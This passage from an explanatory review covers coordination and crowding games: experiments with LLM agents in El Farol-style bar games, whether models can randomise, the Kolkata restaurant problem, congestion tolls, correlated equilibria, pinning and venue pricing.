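The agents in these two studies could not communicate. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), 20 copies of GPT-4o could talk while moving around a 50-by-50 grid with a bar in the middle. The bar was uncomfortable when 12 or more agents were inside. Only agents inside were told this, but any agent could message others nearby.

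In ten runs, the number of agents in the bar rose to the limit and settled slightly above it. Agents inside stayed put 76 percent of the time when the bar was comfortable and 42 percent when it was crowded. Those that had been there longest were the least likely to leave. In one run, an agent repeatedly went outside and told the others that it was making room for them.

This looks steadier than the swings in Arthur's model, and the grid may be one reason. An agent moves at most one square at a time, so a crowd cannot appear or disappear in a single round. We can infer little from the results about how well the agents coordinated, because the prompt gave them no goal or payoff, so an agent that stayed in a crowded bar to chat had not failed. When Takata and colleagues replaced the bar with a library, the agents stopped gathering in groups before they went in, so part of their behaviour came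 from what the model had learned about bars. It is still unknown whether a larger model would manage the crowding better.

*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) kept the model the same and varied what agents could see of one another. Ten copies of a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, played a bar game for 20 rounds. An agent that went to the bar received 10 if at most six agents went and −2 if more did, while an agent that stayed home received 1. All agents were told the previous attendance. Ilami and Heydari then added links, each of which let one agent see another's past choices.

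The table shows the group's total payoff, with each round counting 5 percent less than the one before. The last four rows are calculations for comparison.

| Group | Total payoff |
|---|---|
| No links | 192 |
| 40 links, concentrated on a few central agents | 163 |
| 40 links, mostly within two separate clusters | 110 |
| All 90 possible links | 125 |
| Everyone stays at home | 128 |
| Everyone goes with probability 0.71 (symmetric mixed equilibrium) | 128 |
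| Everyone tosses a fair coin | 510 |
| Exactly six go every round | 821 |

Seeing one another's choices made the agents do worse. When every agent was linked to every other, they earned slightly less than if they had all stayed at home. Even without links, they earned less than half as much as coin tossers, so hiding information did not remove the need for a way to spread out.

Ilami and Heydari describe links as a channel through which behaviour spreads. In five of their six games, agents moved towards the choices of those they could see, but in the bar game they moved away from them. The losses in the bar game seem to come from agents avoiding the same crowd at the same time, which is herding by common response. This does not explain why the links to central agents did less damage than the clusters. With only four network shapes, Ilami and Heydari do not try to isolate a cause.

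The result contrasts with Duffy and Hopkins's experiment, in which seeing each other's choices helped people to sort themselves. But even the quickest group in that experiment needed more than 50 rounds, and these agents had only 20. Ilami and Heydari also told the agents in the prompt that going was usually the better choice. They had adjusted the game in pilot runs until attendance swung back and forth, so the size of the losses is weak evidence about other settings.

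### A fair test with current models

Stronger models do better in some games that require agents to choose differently from each other. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same model play each other once, without communicating. They gave a score of 0 for a result that matched the game's worst symmetric equilibrium, 1 for the best possible result and −1 for the worst. In one game that rewarded different choices, GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86, while several smaller open models scored below −0.5.

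Two copies given identical prompts would choose each of two actions with the same probabilities, so they would make the same choice at least half the time and could not have scored so well. The high scores suggest that Luna used the labels "Player 1" and "Player 2" to take different roles. Being able to reason about an identical partner helps when the two copies have a difference like this to use.

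Size did not predict success among the 11 open models. In games where two teams shared a resource and each agent had two options, DeepSeek-R1 14B, a reasoning model, did best, scoring 0.51. Its advantage disappeared when agents had three options. Sinishaw and colleagues did not test the strongest models, Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, in the team games, which are the most like the bar, because of the cost.

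In these tests, a model could state probabilities, and the researchers calculated the average result. An agent that has to act must also choose at random with those probabilities, which current models do badly. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, told models to choose one letter with a given probability and another letter otherwise. When the probabilities were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the likelier letter, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies. In one open model, Qwen3.8, reasoning raised the average error from 9 to 18 percentage points.

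This suggests one way better reasoning could hurt a group. In Mori and Johnson's game with four agents and two units, a model might correctly calculate that it should request with probability 0.65. If it then took the likelier action, it would request in every round, and four copies would always overload the supply. Foster found something similar in a two-player game. In all 20 sampled replies for one of the two roles, Haiku calculated the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single choice.

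Showing models their own past choices did not solve the problem. When Foster asked for equal probabilities, most models switched letters in at least 80 percent of consecutive decisions. Agents that alternate like this would keep choosing the same letter as each other if they started with the same one. A tool that supplies random numbers worked much better, reducing the average error of Haiku, Luna and Gemini from between 16 and 19 points to 2 or 3, about what random sampling alone would produce with that many replies. But in the two-player game, some models often chose not to use the tool.

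A fair test of capability would therefore give every model the same game, prompts and history, and run each model with and without random numbers. It would compare models from the same family, or one model with different amounts of reasoning, since in the road experiment reasoning helped one GPT model and harmed another. It would use the same personality descriptions for all models, or none. The groups should have more than four agents. Capacities should include values below and above half the group, so that a general habit of going too often would not be mistaken for good coordination when space is plentiful. Rounds within a group depend on one another, so each model would need many separate groups.

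The researchers would also need to report overloads, unused places, payoffs, how often agents attended and how strongly their choices were correlated. If stronger models reason more alike, the correlation should rise with capability even when average attendance stays the same. If they are merely better at pursuing their own payoffs, attendance should move towards the equilibrium without any rise in correlation. In that case, the remedy would be to change the payoffs rather than use a weaker model, which would cause fewer overloads only by following its instructions less well.

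## The Kolkata restaurants and ways of taking turns

Labourers in Kolkata once ate lunch at the city's many cheap eateries, known as paise restaurants after the smallest Indian coin. A labourer who found one full had no time to walk to another. *The Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem and Resource Utilization* (2007) turned this into a crowding game in which N diners choose among N restaurants every day, all at the same moment and without talking. Each restaurant has one meal. If several diners arrive, it serves one of them at random and the others go hungry.

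There are enough meals for everyone. If the restaurants are equally good, any arrangement with one diner at each is an equilibrium, because a diner who moved would have to compete for a meal. With 100 diners there are about 10^158 such arrangements, and the difficulty is in all settling on the same one.

### From random choice to a rota

If each of N diners picks one of N restaurants uniformly at random, the probability that a given diner doesn't pick a given restaurant is 1 − 1/N, and the probability that no diner picks it is (1 − 1/N)^N. As N grows, this approaches 1/e, so about 37 percent of restaurants get no diners. The other 63 percent each serve one meal, so about 63 percent of diners eat. When all restaurants are equally good, choosing uniformly at random is also the symmetric mixed equilibrium.

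Two papers study rules that might do better: *Statistics of the Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem* (Ghosh, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2010) and *Achieving Maximum Utilization in Optimal Time for Learning or Convergence* (Biswas, Sinha and Chakrabarti, 2023). The table gives results for large populations.

| Rule | Diners served | Days to settle | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 63% | 0 | Nothing |
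| Choose at random, favouring better restaurants | 57% | 0 | An agreed ranking |
| Choose among yesterday's empty restaurants | 46% | About 7 | A public list of yesterday's crowds |
| Return with probability 1/(yesterday's crowd) | 80% | About 10 | Yesterday's crowd at one's own restaurant |
| The same, but whoever ate always returns | 100% | About 2.7N | The same |
| Move up one rank after eating, otherwise stay | 100% | Up to N | An agreed ranking and obedience |
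| Follow a planner's rota | 100% | 0 | A planner, communication and obedience |

Diners do worse if they all avoid yesterday's busy restaurants than if they ignore yesterday's crowds. If 63 percent of restaurants were busy on the first day, all the diners go to the other 37 percent on the second, and only 34 percent of diners eat. The share who eat then rises to 51 percent, falls to 42 percent, and keeps fluctuating until it settles near 46 percent.

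The fourth rule works better because only some of the crowd leaves. If n diners chose the same restaurant, each returns with probability 1/n, so on average one does. Ghosh and colleagues estimate the result by assuming that no restaurant ever gets more than two diners. The distribution stays steady when a fifth of restaurants are empty, three fifths have one diner and a fifth have two. Each day, diners who move then fill 4 percent of all restaurants, and another 4 percent become empty because both their diners left.

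This rule requires little information, but a self-interested diner would not always follow it. Under the same approximation, a diner who shared a restaurant with one other person has about a 69 percent chance of eating the next day if she returns and 57 percent if she moves, so she would rather the other person moved.

If diners who ate always return to the same restaurant the next day, a restaurant that has found a customer never becomes empty again, so eventually everyone eats. The wait is long because the last hungry diner must happen to pick the last empty restaurant. With 100 diners, she leaves the restaurant she shares half the time and then has a 1 in 99 chance of picking the empty one, so her search takes 198 days on average. Based on simulations, Biswas and colleagues conjecture that about 80 percent may be the most that diners with one day's memory can achieve quickly. The limit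 is not sharp, since diners who are more reluctant to leave crowded restaurants eventually get more meals but take longer to reach that level.

Diners find separate restaurants more easily when there is spare capacity. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a version in which diners who ate alone return to the same restaurant, and diners from crowded restaurants return with probability p. In a large population, every diner eventually eats alone if there are fewer than (1 + p)/2 diners per restaurant. With p = 0.8, the threshold is 0.9 diners per restaurant, or ten percent spare capacity.

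Under the rota, everyone eats from the first day and the diners take turns at the best restaurants. A planner lines up the diners, sends each to the restaurant matching her place, and has everyone move one rank each day. Diners can reach the same rota without a planner by following the sixth rule. Suppose three diners all start at the best restaurant. The one who eats goes next to the worst, and the other two stay. Two eat on the second day and all three on the third. But a short-sighted diner who had just eaten at the best restaurant would refuse to follow the rule, because it would send her straight to the worst.

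### Clubs, castes and taking turns

Agreement among only some of the agents also helps. *Stability of Dining Clubs in the Kolkata Paise Problem* (Harlalka, Belmonte and Griffin, 2023) models a club whose members agree to choose different restaurants while everyone else chooses at random. If half the population belongs, 79 percent of members eat, compared with 61 percent of outsiders. Joining always improves an agent's chance of eating, so the club grows until it includes everyone.

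The club is more fragile if members who eat share their food with members who don't. When every hungry outsider can pose as a member and take a share, the club grows only if it starts with more than about 58 percent of the population, and otherwise collapses.

*MAD Chairs* (Santos-Lang and Homan, 2025) considers a harder case, in which there are more players than seats and nobody wins a seat that more than one player chooses. Under turn-taking, players keep track of past favours and leave free seats to those who are owed most. Under a "caste" rule, the same players always get the free seats. Santos-Lang and Homan prove that caste players would all convert to turn-taking, but the proof compares the lowest-ranked caste player's present outcome with what she would get if everyone took turns. They also argue that a single player gains nothing by leaving either system, so a population could remain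 stuck with castes.

Alliances can also undermine turn-taking. With three players and two seats, each player wins a third of the time by taking turns, but two players who ally against the other can each win half the time. The excluded player can respond by repeatedly choosing the weaker ally's seat until the alliance is no longer worthwhile.

### Charging for delay

A charge can make people take account of the delay they cause others. Suppose 100 drivers choose between a ring road that always takes 50 minutes and a bridge that takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every driver on it. Without a charge, 40 drivers cross the bridge, which then also takes 50 minutes, so the 100 trips take 5,000 minutes in total.

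Total travel time would be lowest, at 4,600 minutes, if 20 drivers crossed in 30 minutes each. One more driver would delay each of them by a minute, so the right charge is the amount of money a driver values as much as 20 minutes. The 30-minute crossing plus the charge is then equivalent to 50 minutes, the same as the ring road, so nobody gains by switching. In general, the charge is the number of users multiplied by the delay that one more user adds for each. *Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) explains that when traffic is treated as a continuous flow, every equilibrium under this charge minimises total delay.

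Drivers respond out of self-interest, as long as they cannot avoid paying. But every driver in the example still loses 50, in time or money. The entire saving of 400 minutes goes into the revenue, so drivers benefit only if somebody spends that money on them.

New York has charged most cars $9 to enter central Manhattan in the daytime since January 2025. The city transit authority's first-year report, *Less Traffic, Better Transit* (MTA, 2026), found that 11 percent fewer vehicles entered and that the toll raised over $550 million for public transport. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) compared New York with other large American cities and estimated that speeds in the zone rose by 11 percent. Traffic also sped up on roads leading to the zone. Most of drivers' total benefit came from the many untolled trips, each of which became slightly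 faster. A flat toll on one district is still far from the ideal charge, which would vary by road and hour.

An outdated charge may do little harm. If the ring road slows to 70 minutes, the best charge for the bridge rises to 30. Leaving it at 20 gives a total travel time of 6,200 minutes, compared with 6,100 at the best charge and 7,000 with none. If ten drivers cross whatever the charge, the others adjust and the number crossing is still 20. The number exceeds 20 only when more than 20 drivers ignore the charge.

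*Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017) points out that the simple formula does not work when drivers value time and money differently. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (2019) shows that when traffic is modelled as individual users rather than a continuous flow, the best equilibrium under the charge is still optimal, but the worst can be more wasteful than with no charge.

Charges also don't determine who goes where. Equally good restaurants would all have the same charge, and diners choosing at random would still leave 37 percent empty. A charge that changed daily with traffic could make swings worse. On the bridge, it would double the cost each extra driver adds, and learners like those on the two roads overshoot more easily when costs rise steeply.

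### A signal that gives each agent its part

Suppose an organiser writes each restaurant's name on a card, shuffles the cards and deals one to every diner each morning. If the others follow their cards, a diner who follows hers is sure to eat. If she goes elsewhere, she competes with the diner assigned there and eats only half the time. So she does best to follow her card, even though nobody enforces it.

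Such a scheme is a *correlated equilibrium*, in which an outside signal assigns each agent a part, and each gains by following it as long as the others do. It achieves more than the private random numbers that helped some language models share servers, because those numbers are independent, whereas no two diners get the same card. *Minority Games With Applications to Distributed Decision Making and Control* (Ranadheera, Maghsudi and Hossain, 2016) mentions a proof that a correlated equilibrium exists when wireless users compete for many channels, but this leaves open who sends the signal.

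Diners have less reason to follow their cards when the restaurants differ in quality. Suppose the best meal is worth 10 and the worst is worth 4. A diner sent to the worst restaurant could go to the best instead and eat there half the time, for an average of 5. She will follow the card only if the worst meal is worth at least half as much as the best. A rota has the same problem, though a patient diner may accept a bad meal if refusing would end the arrangement.

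Drawing 60 names from a hat each week for the swimming pool is also a correlated equilibrium, and it spreads the evenings at home among the members. But it depends on the organiser knowing the pool's capacity. If the capacity fell to 50 and she still invited 60, all 60 would have a bad evening. If it rose to 70 and members noticed, each of the 40 told to stay at home would want to come, and together they would overfill the pool.

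A few disobedient members do as much damage. If 60 swimmers are invited and one more comes, the evening is spoiled for all 61, whereas a diner who ignores her card takes a meal from at most one other person. The organiser could invite only 55 to leave a margin, but then five places go unused whenever everyone obeys.

### Agents that never switch

*Pinning*, which controls a system by fixing some agents' choices, needs no daily signal. Suppose 100 drivers use two identical roads, and each takes road A with a probability equal to yesterday's share on road B. If 70 start on A, the number on A alternates between 70 and 30, apart from chance variation. If ten drivers always take A, ten always take B and the other 80 follow the same rule as before, the number on A goes 70, 34, 63, 40, 58 and so on, with each day's imbalance a fifth smaller than the last.

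Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Controlling herding in minority game systems*, simulated a network of 1,001 agents that reacted in this way to their neighbours' choices. They fixed the choices of the best-connected agents first. The swings were smallest when about 40 percent of agents were fixed, though a smaller share was enough when agents had more neighbours. Fixing too many agents can do harm if their choices lean to one side. If 60 of the 100 drivers always take road A, the other 40 cannot balance the roads even if they all take road B.

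While the swings last, a self-interested driver has good reason to volunteer to stay on one road. If each road's share of the traffic alternates between 70% and 30%, the average driver is on the busier road seven days in ten, but a driver who never switches is on it only five days in ten. Minority-game agents who allowed for their own effect on the crowd settled into fixed choices for a related reason. Once the roads are balanced, staying on one road no longer has an advantage, but drivers have no reason to switch either.

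The volunteers are worse off if they are unevenly placed. With 20 drivers fixed to road A and none to B, the split settles at about 56 to 44, and those 20 have the slower trip every day. They would have to be paid or forced to stay.

The scheme still works if some drivers abandon it, but more slowly. If half of the 20 drivers fixed evenly across the roads start switching again, the imbalance shrinks by a tenth each day instead of a fifth. Fixed drivers cannot respond to a change in capacity, so the others must do all the adjusting, which they can do as long as each road can still carry the drivers fixed to it. Warning a minority of AI commuters had a steadying effect similar to that of fixed drivers.

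### Venues that set their own prices

Owners of bars, roads and restaurants can also change their terms to attract or discourage customers, which the models so far have left out. In *Selfish routing games with priority lanes* (2026), drivers on each road can pay a fee to travel faster. If delays rise linearly with traffic and the fee equals the delay that a paying driver imposes on others, drivers' choices produce the lowest possible total delay.

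A profit-seeking owner may choose different prices. Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos (2026), in *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design*, note that a bar could use its price to steady attendance, or could overcharge and accept fewer customers. They simulated such a bar with ten customers in *AI-Farol* (2026). The table shows averages for runs of 1,000 rounds. The total is the customers' enjoyment minus the bar's running costs, so the price affects it only through attendance. The customers' gain is the total minus the bar's profit.

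| Customers | Bar's price | Attendance | Bar's profit | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average past attendance | Fixed | 5.7 | 54.6 | −20.5 | 34.1 |
| Shift to rules that would have paid more | Fixed | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Shift to rules that would have paid more | Learned by trial and error | 8.6 | 49.0 | −6.8 | 42.1 |
| Estimate one another's habits | Based on a demand forecast | 5.0 | 8.7 | 32.8 | 41.5 |

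When the bar's price was fixed, almost all the customers who learned from payoffs stopped coming, and the bar lost money. A bar that learned its price by trial and error won them back by charging about 6 instead of 10.

The deserted bar also shows that customers can pass a common test of learning and still coordinate badly. Customers in the second row use *no-regret learning*, which means that over time they do about as well as if they had always used their best single rule. When everyone in an unchanging game learns this way, play approaches a weaker form of correlated equilibrium. In the run that Polenakis and colleagues checked, customers' regret (how far they fell short of that best rule) was shrinking towards zero under the fixed price, although that price eventually emptied the bar.

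The last two rows have almost the same total, but the split between the bar and its customers is very different. The trial-and-error bar's profit was larger than the whole gain, so its customers were worse off than if they had stayed at home. Ten runs with ten customers are too few to say which pricing method is better in general, and some results were still changing at the end. Between rounds 100 and 1,000, the trial-and-error bar's average profit rose from 36 to 49 while the total fell from 46.8 to 42.1, probably because the extra customers made the bar too crowded.
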